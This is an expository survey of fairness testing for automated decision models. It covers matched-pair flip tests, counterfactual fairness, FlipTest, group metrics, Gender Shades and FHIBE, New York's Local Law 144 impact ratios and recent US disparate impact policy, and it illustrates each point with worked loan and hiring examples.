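The simplest remedy is to write down which fields must change together. *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents REMI, a tool that finds flips and learns rules describing where they occur. When REMI changes the sex in a record, it also changes "husband" to "wife" and leaves unchanged any field that does not depend on the sensitive attribute.

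One demonstration uses a small hiring program that never receives the applicant's ethnicity. It hires anyone from one of the top five colleges, and anyone whose years of experience minus college rank come to more than −5. The code that generates the applicants worsens the college rank of one ethnic group by five places. The program hires an applicant with 13 years of experience from a college ranked 16th, because the difference is −3. It rejects their counterpart in the disadvantaged group, whose college is ranked 21st, because the difference is −8. Among 30,000 generated applicants, REMI found 2,250 flips of this kind, while a test that changed only the ethnicity would have found none.

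The two rules need different kinds of support. Changing "husband" to "wife" follows from what the words mean, but adding five to the college rank is a claim about how ethnicity affects education, and it is true here only because somebody wrote it into the code. For a real model, the tester would have to estimate the size of the effect, and Akash and colleagues accept that nobody can verify whether such counterparts are valid when the model is a black box.

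A tester can also use rules to discard inputs that describe impossible people. In *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks*, Monjezi, Tan and colleagues (2023) describe DICE, a tool that tries every combination of the sensitive attributes, including age. They warn that some combinations are unrealistic and cause false positives, and they suggest constraints such as a minimum age for being married. That rule would remove a married child, but the tester would need another to remove a 22-year-old with a doctorate and 15 years of work experience.

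Rules take almost no resources to run, but writing them takes time and knowledge of the domain. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça et al., 2025) reports interviews with 22 practitioners at a South American software company. Fairness testing there was mostly ad hoc, and the obstacles included time constraints and gaps in the teams' knowledge of fairness.

### Counterfactual fairness

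Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, replace individual rules with a causal model of the whole record. The causal model contains an equation for each feature, which may depend on the sensitive attribute A, on other features and on background factors U that no feature in the model causes. Let Ŷ[A←a′] be the decision a person would receive if A were set to a′ and everything that A causes changed accordingly. A model is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and attribute a, every decision y and every alternative a′,

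P(Ŷ[A←a] = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A←a′] = y | X = x, A = a).

The loan model from the ten-application example shows how this differs from changing race alone. That model approves green applicants when income plus savings is at least 50, and purple applicants when income alone is at least 45. Suppose that being purple lowers a person's savings by 8 and does not affect income. A purple applicant has an income of 35 and savings of 12, and the model refuses the loan. The test then takes three steps:

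1. Abduction: work out the background factors from the record. This applicant would have saved 20 without the disadvantage.
2. Action: set race to green.
3. Prediction: recompute the features that race affects, which gives savings of 20, and run the model.

Income plus savings is now 55, so the model approves the loan and the pair's two decisions differ. If the tester had changed only the race, the total would have been 47, the model would have refused again, and the pair would have passed the test.

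The two tests can also disagree in the opposite direction. In another example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer predicts accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than other drivers. A model that uses only car colour overcharges them, yet a tester who changed only race would find no flips, because race is not an input. Adding race as an input lets the model correct for the preference. In a simple version, let the colour score be X = A + U, where A is race and U is aggressiveness, and let the prediction be λ(X − A), which equals λU. If race changes from a to a′ while X stays fixed, the prediction changes by λ(a − a′), so the model fails the narrow test for discrimination. If X changes along with A, the prediction stays at λU and the model is counterfactually fair.

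All of this depends on the causal model being right. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that the equations are in general impossible to falsify, even with experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations. They recommend treating any such model as provisional. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that the tester must choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and how to measure their closeness to the real one. Choosing the distance d in the definition by Dwork and colleagues poses much the same difficulty.

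Kusner and colleagues applied their method to a survey of 21,790 American law students. To predict first-year grades, they assumed that each student has a hidden level of knowledge, independent of race and sex, which affects their earlier grades, entrance test and first-year results. Race and sex also affect those scores directly. Under this model, changing a student's race shifted the predictions of an ordinary regression, while changing sex made almost no difference. A predictor that used only the estimated knowledge was counterfactually fair but slightly less accurate than the regression, with a typical error of 0.929 against 0.873. Someone who thinks unequal schooling affects knowledge would reject the independence assumption and calculate different counterparts from the same records.

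### FlipTest

Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019), in *FlipTest*, avoid the causal model by matching members of one group to similar members of the other. They use optimal transport, a mathematical method for turning one distribution into another as cheaply as possible. Given equally many people in both groups, it finds the one-to-one matching f that minimises the average cost

(1/n) × Σ c(xᵢ, f(xᵢ)),

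where c(x, x′) measures how different two people are. Black and colleagues use the square of the total difference across features.

The method must give everyone a partner, so it doesn't always pair people with their closest match. Suppose three purple applicants have savings of 2, 6 and 10, and three green applicants have 6, 10 and 14. Pairing the purple applicants who have 6 and 10 with the green applicants who have the same savings leaves 2 to be paired with 14, and the sum of squared differences is 12² = 144. Pairing 2 with 6, 6 with 10 and 10 with 14 reduces the sum to 3 × 4² = 48, so that is the optimal matching. Each purple applicant is paired with the green applicant who has the same rank in their own group, and the difference in savings between the groups stays in the comparison.

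Finding the exact matching takes too long for large datasets, and Black and colleagues found that it changed drastically from one sample to the next. They therefore approximated it with a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network generates counterparts while another learns to distinguish them from real members of the target group. A penalty keeps each counterpart close to the original person. To measure how many flips the approximation itself produces, they matched two samples from the same distribution, where a perfect method with unlimited data would produce none. They got 167 flips in one direction and 148 in the other, each about 3% of the data.

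One case study uses arrest records from Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which the city compiled to identify people likely to be involved in violent crime. Black and colleagues built a deliberately biased model that uses only age and drug arrests. Of the 3,683 black people it marked as high risk, 1,290 had white counterparts whom it marked as low risk. Of the 37,877 black people it marked as low risk, only 4 had white counterparts whom it marked as high risk. FlipTest also ranks the features that differ most between flipped people and their counterparts, and this ranking correctly pointed to drug arrests. Since race was not an input, a test that changed only race could not have found the bias.

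In a second study, on artificial hiring data, the model hired similar shares of men (27%) and women (30%). But of 10,000 women, it rejected 715 whose male counterparts it hired, and hired 1,215 whose male counterparts it rejected. The model used hair length as a proxy for sex to even out the hiring rates. This helped women with long hair and harmed women with short hair, who often had more work experience.

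Black and colleagues also ran FlipTest on the law school data, with a model that predicts whether a student will finish in the top half of the class. Counterparts from the causal model of Kusner and colleagues produced 811 flips against black students, while those from FlipTest produced 835. Neither method produced any flips in favour of black students. The agreement suggests that a tester can get similar results without specifying a causal model, at least on these data. It does not show that either set of counterparts is correct. The tested model also used race directly, which makes flips easier to find.

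The method needs a good sample from each group and a suitable cost function, and it can produce odd pairs when the groups differ greatly. In another test on the Chicago data, limited to people whose true label was high risk, it matched some older black people with younger white people because nearly all the white people in that set were young. The resulting flips reflected the model's reliance on age. Black and colleagues therefore treat a flip as a reason to investigate further, since the difference may be justified.

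### Generators guided by real data

Some test generators are designed to keep every input realistic. Akash and colleagues describe LIMI, which searches for flips in a latent space, a compressed representation of the data. If a generative model has learned this representation from real records, most points in it should correspond to plausible people. The tester needs enough data to train the generative model, and people who are rare in the data will probably be rare in the tests. Even a realistic record can lead to an invalid pair. For example, changing only the sex in a husband's record gives a female husband.

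CausalFT, the tool introduced in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, allows one feature besides the sensitive attribute to differ within a pair. It estimates a causal graph from the training data with LiNGAM, a method that assumes linear relationships, and selects the feature that the sensitive attribute affects most strongly. For age in the census data, this might be marital status, so a pair may differ in both.

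The researchers combined CausalFT with six existing generators and tested it on eight datasets and four kinds of model. It improved the results in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons, or 93%, and added at most about 270 seconds. It found up to 420 more flips than the original generator, but some increase is expected because two features can differ instead of one. CausalFT also picks the second person at random from those who differ in the two chosen features, so that person's marital status may not be the one the change in age would have caused. The results show that CausalFT is good at finding differences in treatment, but they are weaker evidence that its pairs are better comparisons, because some flips may be due to marital status alone.

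### The objection that race and sex cannot change alone

All these methods assume that a person's race or sex can change while at least something else about the person stays the same. This idea is much older than fairness testing. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) traces the same causal notion of discrimination through fairness criteria, American law and audit studies, in which researchers send matched applications to real employers. According to an essay in Phenomenal World (2019), the computer scientist Judea Pearl supports his causal theory of discrimination with the court ruling in Carson v. Bethlehem Steel, where the central issue is how the employer would have treated an employee who differed only in race.

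Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this picture is wrong. Her title refers to a 1984 comedy sketch in which Murphy wears white make-up to find out how New Yorkers treat a white man. She accepts that such experiments are possible in practice. In her view, however, race is a product of history, including slavery, segregation and unequal access to jobs, and skin colour is only a sign of it. People interpret a person's other traits in light of that sign, so two people with the same traits but different races are not otherwise identical, and an experiment that changes the sign does not isolate race. Kohler-Hausmann also considers discrimination a thick ethical concept, one that both describes an action and judges it. On this view, no measurement of cause and effect can identify discrimination without a moral theory of what is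 fair.

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) makes a similar argument against causal diagrams. These diagrams assume modularity, meaning that one causal link can change while the others stay the same. In the 1970s, Berkeley's graduate school admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it disappeared within departments. Pearl's diagram of this case separates a direct effect of sex on admission from an indirect effect through the choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association of some subjects with men is part of what sex means in society, so changing that association would change the category itself.

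They compare sex with being Catholic. A diagram might have one node for "Catholic" and another for attending Sunday Mass. The diagram would then imply that Catholicism would be otherwise unchanged if every Catholic went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, which is absurd. They also compare sex with having attached earlobes. Rejecting applicants for their earlobes would be irrational and unkind, but it would not be discrimination in the usual sense, because earlobes have no social significance. If sex were merely a physical trait, the same would be true of rejecting women. They conclude that researchers should model what makes up a social category before debating which treatment of it is unfair.

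Kusner and colleagues had already defended the causal approach, arguing that it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat "changing a person's race" as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if making all of them together is not. For example, an experiment that changes the name on a job application changes how the employer perceives the applicant's race, which is one aspect of race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) call this focus on perception the predominant view in causal inference, and challenge the practice of inferring discrimination from an effect of perceived race.

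The objection does little to weaken the basic result of a pair test, because a tester can change one field in a program's input without changing the others. A pair test can even detect a simple version of what Kohler-Hausmann describes, since the loan model counts the savings of green applicants but not those of purple ones. But her argument does weaken the inference from "no flips" to "no racial discrimination", because the other fields in the record may already reflect a person's race. It is also a serious problem for counterfactual fairness, which relies on separating race from its effects.

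### Holding proxies fixed or letting them change

A tester therefore has to choose what to test. Keeping all the proxies fixed shows whether the model uses the sensitive attribute directly. Changing them with the attribute shows whether the model treats a comparable member of the other group differently for any reason, including differences in wealth or education that past discrimination may have caused. Some laws cover the second case as well. Black and colleagues point out that disparate impact in the United States and indirect discrimination in the United Kingdom do not require a causal link to the protected attribute.

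If a bank deletes the race field from its loan model, the model will pass every test for direct use of race, because the two inputs in each pair are now identical. Only a test that also lets savings or postcode change can find a problem with such a model, but it will also pick up differences that the bank may be able to justify. When the sensitive attribute is sex, both kinds of test should change "husband" to "wife", because the word itself states the person's sex.

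Black and colleagues illustrate the choice with an artificial model that judges people only by their number of previous arrests, which tends to be higher in one group. Comparing people with the same number of arrests shows no difference in treatment beyond chance. FlipTest, which matches people across the two groups' distributions, found 2,572 flips among 10,000 people, all to the disadvantage of the group with more arrests. Those people had on average 1.44 more arrests than their counterparts. Black and colleagues consider it reasonable to hold arrests fixed if they strongly indicate reoffending, but harder to justify if they have nothing to do with crime. Kusner and colleagues give a reason for caution even in the first case, since heavier policing of a neighbourhood leads to more arrests there, whether or not its residents commit more crime.

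The tester can also decide feature by feature. Path-specific methods allow effects of race that pass through features considered fair, and count the rest as discrimination. For a loan, a bank might allow effects through income but not through postcode. A second essay in Phenomenal World (2019) suggests this might in theory answer Kohler-Hausmann, because it covers more of the ways race affects people's lives. However, *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) notes that these methods assume a known causal graph, and somebody still has to decide which paths are fair.

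Where a causal model is available, it makes sense to run both tests on the same record. The purple applicant with an income of 35 and savings of 12 is still refused when only the race changes, but is approved when the savings change as well. The bank then knows that this applicant's refusal depends on the effect of race on savings, and can consider whether savings should count.

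## How a demographically diverse set is built and scored

A bank that wants to test its loan model for group fairness goes through six steps:

1. Choose the groups to compare, such as green and purple applicants.
2. Obtain inputs with enough members of each group.
3. Record each person's group.
4. Run the model on every input.
5. Compute a rate for each group, such as the share of applications approved.
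6. Compare the gap between the rates, or their ratio, with a threshold.

One run per input is usually enough, even if the model's answers vary from run to run. This variation makes each group's rate less precise, but it doesn't systematically widen the gaps between groups, whereas it does inflate the flip rate for matched pairs. Choices in the other steps can change the verdict.

### From a confusion table to a verdict

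In this example, which uses invented figures, the bank once lent to 1,000 applicants regardless of the model's advice, so it knows which of them repaid. It now runs the model on all their applications. A confusion table counts the model's decisions separately for applicants who repaid and those who did not.

| | Green | Purple |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, model approves | 405 | 180 |
| Repaid, model refuses | 45 | 60 |
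| Defaulted, model approves | 45 | 48 |
| Defaulted, model refuses | 105 | 112 |
| Total | 600 | 400 |

To check statistical parity, the bank compares approval rates and ignores who repaid. The model approves 450 of 600 green applicants (75%) and 228 of 400 purple applicants (57%). The gap is 18 percentage points, and the ratio of the purple rate to the green rate is 0.76.

Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same approval rate among people who repaid and the same approval rate among people who defaulted. Among people who repaid, the model approves 405 of 450 green applicants (90%) and 180 of 240 purple applicants (75%), so it violates equalized odds by a gap of 15 points. Among people who defaulted, it approves 30% of each group.

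The error rates also help explain the 18-point gap in approvals. If the model approved 90% of purple repayers, as it does for green ones, it would approve 66% of all purple applicants, and the gap would halve to 9 points. The other 9 points arise because 75% of green applicants repaid, compared with 60% of purple applicants.

The choice between a gap and a ratio matters most when an outcome is rare. If a model approves 4% of one group and 2% of another, the gap is 2 points but the ratio is 0.5. The ratio of the refusal rates, 96% and 98%, is 0.98, so a tester who uses ratios also has to decide which outcome to count.

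A significance test can replace the fixed threshold. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* uses one for models that output a number. The test assumes the model is fair, for instance that its average prediction or error is the same in both groups, and rejects that assumption if the data fit it too poorly. In a case study on school grades, several models showed significant differences between boys and girls. But significance only means that chance is an unlikely explanation. In a large enough set, a gap of a tenth of a point can be significant, so the tester still has to judge whether the gap is big enough to matter.

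### Held-out, balanced and generated sets

The most common source of inputs is held-out data, which consists of real records that the developer did not use to train the model. These records describe people similar to those the model will assess, and they often include true outcomes. However, they may contain very few members of a small group, and the past applicants they describe may differ from future ones.

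A tester can instead draw equal numbers from each group. This saves effort if running the model or checking the true outcome is expensive. If the draw within each group is random, the groups' expected approval rates stay at 75% and 57%. But the overall approval rate falls from 67.8% to 66%, so the tester should not report 66% as the bank's own rate.

Balancing the true outcomes as well has a larger effect. With equal numbers of repayers and defaulters in each group, the model would approve 60% of green applicants and 52.5% of purple ones. The approval gap would shrink from 18 points to 7.5, although the model has not changed. The error rates would stay the same, so such a set is suitable for testing equalized odds but not statistical parity.

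If there are too few real records, a tester can generate new ones. *Data Synthesis for Testing Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Saha, Aggarwal and Hans, 2021) describes AITest, a tool that learns from real records how the columns vary together and generates similar records. The user can choose the mix of men and women. On census data, the ratio of favourable outcomes between the disadvantaged and the advantaged group was 0.41 for held-out records. It ranged from 0.77 to 0.91 for five generated sets, whose mixes ran from three women per man to three men per woman. The usual threshold is 0.8, so three of the five generated sets passed and the held-out records failed.

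The mix is unlikely to be the reason, because each rate is calculated within one sex. Generated sets with the original mix also gave higher ratios, 0.55 to 0.76 against 0.29 to 0.41 for held-out records. The reason is more probably that AITest samples each numeric column from its relationship with just one other column, which weakens some of the links between sex and the features the model uses. A generated set can therefore miss much of a group gap even when each record looks realistic.

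### Themis's group score

Themis, the tool that estimates flip rates from random inputs, can also compute a group score. It fixes the sensitive attribute at one value, fills in every other field at random and runs the model until the margin of error for the approval rate is small enough. It repeats this for each other value. The score is the highest approval rate minus the lowest. In an example from Galhotra and colleagues, the model approves 23% of green applicants and 65% of purple ones, so the score is 0.42.

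The user's margin of error applies to each rate, and the score's margin is larger. If both rates have a margin of 5 points, their difference has a margin of about 7. With more than two groups, the score also depends only on the highest and lowest rates. Galhotra and colleagues mention the standard deviation of the rates as an alternative.

Themis draws every combination of values with equal probability, so income and savings have the same distribution in both groups, though in real data the distributions may differ. Suppose the bank removes race from its model and approves everyone whose income and savings add up to at least 50,000. Incomes are spread evenly between 20,000 and 80,000, and savings between 0 and 20,000. The model approves two thirds of the random applicants in each group, so the group score is zero.

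Now suppose the bank's real purple applicants have the same incomes as the green applicants but average savings of 4,000 rather than 10,000. The model approves 57% of purple applicants and still approves 67% of green applicants, a gap of 10 points. Random inputs cannot reveal this gap because they remove the connection between race and savings, so they show only whether the model responds to race itself.

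The apparent score uses inputs typical of real applicants, so it would include the effect of inputs correlated with race. Galhotra and colleagues give the example of Amazon's software, which in 2016 excluded minority neighbourhoods from free same-day delivery. The software did not use race explicitly, but the exclusion occurred because other inputs were correlated with race. A group test could have found this problem only with realistic inputs.

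Themis can also combine attributes, for instance by comparing all four combinations of race and age bracket. Galhotra and colleagues prove that adding an attribute never lowers the group score. The approval rate for green applicants is an average of the rates for younger and older green applicants, so one of those two rates must be at least as high as the average and one at least as low. If the score for race alone exceeds the user's threshold, Themis can therefore skip every combination that includes race.

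### Gender Shades

Sometimes no existing dataset contains enough people from every group. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) wanted to test commercial systems that classify a face as male or female. In the two existing image sets they examined, people with lighter skin made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other, and darker-skinned women only 4.4% and 7.4%.

"Gender Shades" built its own set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries had high shares of women in parliament, and the photographs were public. The researchers grouped people by skin type instead of race, because racial categories differ between countries and people of one race can have very different skin tones. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, which the researchers combined into lighter and darker.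 They determined gender from names, titles and appearance. Each of the four combinations of skin type and gender made up between 21% and 30% of the set.

These are the shares of each group that the three systems misclassified in 2017:

| | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
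| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's overall error rate of 6.3% reveals little about the differences between groups. Error rates differ by 8 points between women and men, by 12 points between people with darker and lighter skin, and by almost 21 points between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

Skin type largely coincided with continent, and the European photographs tended to have higher resolution, so image quality could have caused some of the errors. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the photographs were as good as the European ones and the skin types more varied. Among the South African photographs, Microsoft's system misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. Image quality is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap, though darker skin may still have coincided with other features rare in the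 training data, such as particular hairstyles.

### FHIBE

Buolamwini and Gebru used public photographs and judged skin type and gender by looking at them. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes FHIBE, a Sony AI set of 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Data vendors recruited these participants through crowdsourcing, and the participants instead sent in photographs of themselves and reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry. They gave consent, received a median payment of 12 times the local minimum wage, and can withdraw their images at any time and keep the payment.

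To build the set, Sony AI paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images, of which it kept about a third, and about $450,000 more for quality checks, legal services and a data platform. The set is diverse, but it does not represent the users of any particular product. About 45% of it comes from Africa and 4% from Europe. When a tester combines age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, the set splits into 1,234 groups, with a median of nine images per group. Xiang and colleagues therefore considered only groups with at least ten people when they looked for the best and worst treated.

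A result can also depend heavily on the image set. Models that detect people in images were more accurate for darker skin tones on FHIBE but more accurate for lighter skin tones on another set, FACET. Using FHIBE's detailed labels, Xiang and colleagues found that one model's accuracy depended on how much of the person's body was visible. Among images where most of the body was visible, they found no significant difference between skin tones. A smaller sample makes significance harder to reach, so this does not prove that the model is equally accurate for all skin tones. But it suggests that an accuracy gap between groups can come from how people in the images happened to pose.

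### True labels and group records

Calculating error rates requires true labels, which in lending are records of who repaid. Invented applicants have no such records, so Themis's group score can measure only statistical parity.

Real records usually lack outcomes for applicants the bank refused. If the bank followed the current model's decisions, the model approved 100% of known repayers in both groups. The equal opportunity test would therefore pass no matter whom the model refused.

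Other labels exist but are wrong. Chen and colleagues define label bias as the influence of irrelevant factors on how people produce the labels. Suppose the bank in the confusion table had no repayment records and instead used the past judgements of a loan officer, who wrongly judged that 40 of the 240 purple repayers would default. The model learned from similar judgements and refuses the same 40 people. The bank's file now lists 200 purple repayers, of whom the model approves 180. That is 90%, the same rate as for green applicants, so the test no longer shows the 15-point gap.

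The file now also lists 200 purple defaulters, and the model approves 48 of them, or 24%. It approves 30% of green defaulters, so it seems only a little stricter with purple applicants who would default. The gap in approval rates is still 18 points because it does not depend on the labels. A large gap in approval rates alongside equal error rates is therefore a reason to check where the labels came from.

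Missing group records can change any of these results. Suppose the model refused another 50 applicants, none of whom stated their race. The ratio of approval rates would fall from 0.76 to 0.68 if they were all purple and rise to 0.82 if they were all green. Missing records for fewer than 5% of the applicants could therefore determine whether the model passes a threshold of 0.8.

Some testers fill such gaps by guessing race or gender from a photograph. Xiang and colleagues warn that these guesses can entrench stereotypes and make later results less valid. The errors are also unlikely to be random. For example, if software misclassifies prosperous purple applicants as green, the purple approval rate will look lower than it is.

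### The four-fifths rule and New York's impact ratios

The threshold of 0.8 comes from American employment law. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, a group's selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The loan model's ratio of 0.76 would fail this test, although the guidelines cover employment, not lending.

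New York City's Local Law 144 uses the same calculation. Employers may use an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor groups people by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of them, then divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group to get an impact ratio. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the overall median. This may miss a disparity near the top of the scale, which matters to an employer who interviews only the highest-scoring 5%.

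The calculation does not require true labels, so auditors do not need to know who would have been good at the job. They normally have to use records from real use of the tool, but may use other test data if there are too few records for a statistically significant audit. The department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), does not define statistical significance or set any standard for the test data, but it forbids auditors to infer anyone's race or sex. They must leave out people whose group is unknown and report how many there are.

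Small groups receive special treatment. An auditor may omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and publish the group's size and selection rate. The rule includes a worked example with 2,571 applicants in 14 combinations of sex, race and ethnicity. These are three of them:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
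| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

The 17 women are the only group in the example that fails the four-fifths rule, with a ratio below 0.8. The auditor may leave their ratio out because they make up 0.7% of the applicants. This is statistically reasonable, since selecting one more of them would have raised their ratio to 0.90, but the reported ratios would then show no group failing the rule.

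Because the 2% limit is based on a group's share of the data, a very small group can stay in when the dataset is small. In the rule's second example, which has 168 people, a group of four men is large enough to stay in. Three of the four scored above the median, which ties them for the highest rate. If all four had, their 100% rate would have become the standard for every other group, and the ratio for the 16 Hispanic men would have dropped from 1.00 to 0.75. A minimum number of people per group would prevent this better than a percentage.

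Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios, but it sets no passing mark and does not require them to stop using a tool after a bad result. Other discrimination laws still apply. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of the law "ineffective" in December 2025.

### Disparate impact in federal policy

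In American law, disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a practice applied to everyone harms one group more than another without sufficient justification, whatever the employer intended. Knappenberger's *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (2026) describes three stages in the traditional procedure for an employment disparate impact claim. The worker shows that a specific policy caused a significant statistical disparity, the employer shows that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose, and the worker must then show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. A low impact ratio is relevant to the first stage. A flip in a matched pair is closer to evidence of disparate treatment, though it does not prove intent.

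Federal agencies have been abandoning disparate impact since April 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order to eliminate its use as far as possible. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without considering the employer's likely intent. Knappenberger reports that, in the office's view, workers must also show that the practice itself, rather than outside factors, caused the disparity. An impact ratio alone cannot show this, since it combines the tool's behaviour with any differences between the applicants.

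Other agencies have changed their policies. The Education Department now treats a school policy as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) cut back its use of disparate impact in August, according to Appel's *FTC pares back disparate impact* (2026). The FTC argued that such cases exceed its authority and effectively make companies take race into account, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

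The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, also plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines. National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, and that the change would not bind other agencies. Workers can still bring their own disparate impact claims because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, in a statute separate from the guidelines.

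New York City's law does not depend on the federal guidelines, but it takes its racial and ethnic categories from a report that large employers file with the EEOC. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing that report. The law firm Seyfarth notes that employers must still file it until the agency has considered public comments and issued a final rule. If the EEOC abolishes the report, employers may stop collecting some of the demographic records that auditors need, and more applicants could fall into the unknown category.

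## Which violations pairs find, which sets find, and how the results are related

A bank that tests its loan model with both matched pairs and a diverse set gets a flip rate from the pairs and a group gap from the set. Either number can be zero while the other is large, so a bank that runs only one test can miss a serious problem. The two numbers are still related by simple arithmetic.

### Flips and the gap in a set of pairs

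Suppose a tester runs n matched pairs, each with a green and a purple version of one application. In b pairs the model approves only the green version, and in c pairs only the purple version. Audits of hiring call these discordant pairs. If the model approves both versions in another m pairs, it approves m + b green applications and m + c purple ones. Therefore

group gap = (b − c)/n,

flip rate = (b + c)/n.

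The gap is never larger than the flip rate, because flips in opposite directions cancel in the gap but add up in the flip rate. The two are equal only when every flip favours the same group.

In the ten applications the tester submitted by hand, two flips favoured green and one favoured purple. The flip rate was 30%, but the gap was only 10 points, because the model approved five green versions and four purple ones. These two figures are enough to calculate how many flips went each way. Half their sum (20%) is the share of pairs that favoured green, and half their difference (10%) is the share that favoured purple.

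### Splitting the gap in a real population

These formulas assume that both groups have the same finances, which is true of a set of pairs but rarely of a bank's customers. Let f(X, A) be the model's decision, 1 for approve and 0 for refuse, and let E_green and E_purple be averages over the real green and purple applicants. The gap is

E_green[f(X, green)] − E_purple[f(X, purple)].

Adding and subtracting E_purple[f(X, green)], the approval rate that purple applicants would have if the model received them as green, splits the gap into two parts:

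race effect = E_purple[f(X, green) − f(X, purple)],

feature effect = E_green[f(X, green)] − E_purple[f(X, green)].

Economists split wage gaps in the same way and call the method the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition.

If a tester makes pairs from the purple applicants' records, the race effect is (b − c)/n. The feature effect comes from differences in income and savings between the groups, so pairs that hold both fixed cannot detect it.

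The size of each part depends on whose records the tester uses. Suppose the model in the ten-application example receives 100 applicants from each group, with these finances in thousands:

| Income and savings | Decision as green | Decision as purple | Green applicants | Purple applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 5 | approve | approve | 40 | 30 |
| 40 and 15 | approve | refuse | 30 | 10 |
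| 46 and 2 | refuse | approve | 10 | 20 |
| 25 and 5 | refuse | refuse | 20 | 40 |

The model approves 70 green applicants and 50 purple ones, a gap of 20 points. If the purple applicants were labeled green, it would approve only 40 of them. The race effect is therefore −10 points and the feature effect is +30. On these figures, being purple helps purple applicants, and their finances account for the whole gap.

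A tester who starts from the green records gets a different answer. The model would approve 50 of the green applicants if they were listed as purple, so the race effect is +20 points and differences in features account for none of the gap. Both calculations are correct. They differ because changing the race helps some profiles and harms others, and these profiles are not equally common in the two groups. A tester who reports a race effect should say which group's records the pairs came from.

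People without access to a model often compare similar records instead. Galhotra and colleagues cite an analysis of risk-scoring software used in American courts. After controlling for criminal history, reoffending, age and gender, the analysis found that the software was still 77% more likely to rate black defendants as at higher risk of committing a future violent crime. Controlling for these features removes their part of the feature effect, but other features may still differ between the groups, so the figure is not proof that changing a defendant's race would change the rating.

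### Two loan models with opposite results

Suppose a bank has 500 green and 500 purple applicants, and its model never receives their race. The model approves anyone with savings of at least 10,000. Of the applicants, 300 green and 150 purple ones have that much. This is the savings model in the table below.

At another bank, each of 500 financial profiles occurs once among the 500 green applicants and once among the 500 purple applicants. This bank's model, called the cancelling model, does take race as an input. It approves 200 profiles and refuses 200 regardless of race, approves 50 only for green applicants, and approves the other 50 only for purple applicants.

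| | Savings model | Cancelling model |
|---|---|---|
| Green applicants approved | 300 of 500 | 250 of 500 |
| Purple applicants approved | 150 of 500 | 250 of 500 |
| Group gap | 30 points | 0 |
| Flip rate | 0 | 20% |

The savings model passes every pair test that changes only race, and its gap is entirely a feature effect. Whether the gap is unfair depends on why purple applicants have less savings and on how well savings predict repayment. Neither test can establish these things, but only the diverse set shows the bank that there is a gap to investigate.

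The cancelling model passes a test of statistical parity even though it refuses 100 people who would have got a loan if they had been of the other race. A diverse set can reveal this only if the tester divides it into groups in which the flips don't cancel. Suppose half the profiles are under 40, and all 50 flips in this half favour green applicants. If the model also approves 100 of these 250 profiles whatever the race, it approves 150 young green applicants and 100 young purple ones, a gap of 20 points. The gap among older applicants is equal and opposite. A tester who divided the set by postcode instead of age might find no gap.

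Equal approval rates can also hide a difference in how carefully a bank selects applicants from each group. Galhotra and colleagues describe a model that approves the 30% of green applicants with the most savings and a random 30% of purple applicants. If the groups have the same finances, 21% of pairs flip in favour of green and 21% in favour of purple, so the flip rate is 42% and the gap in approval rates is zero. Half of the 42% is the instability floor, because the random decisions on purple applicants would also vary between identical runs.

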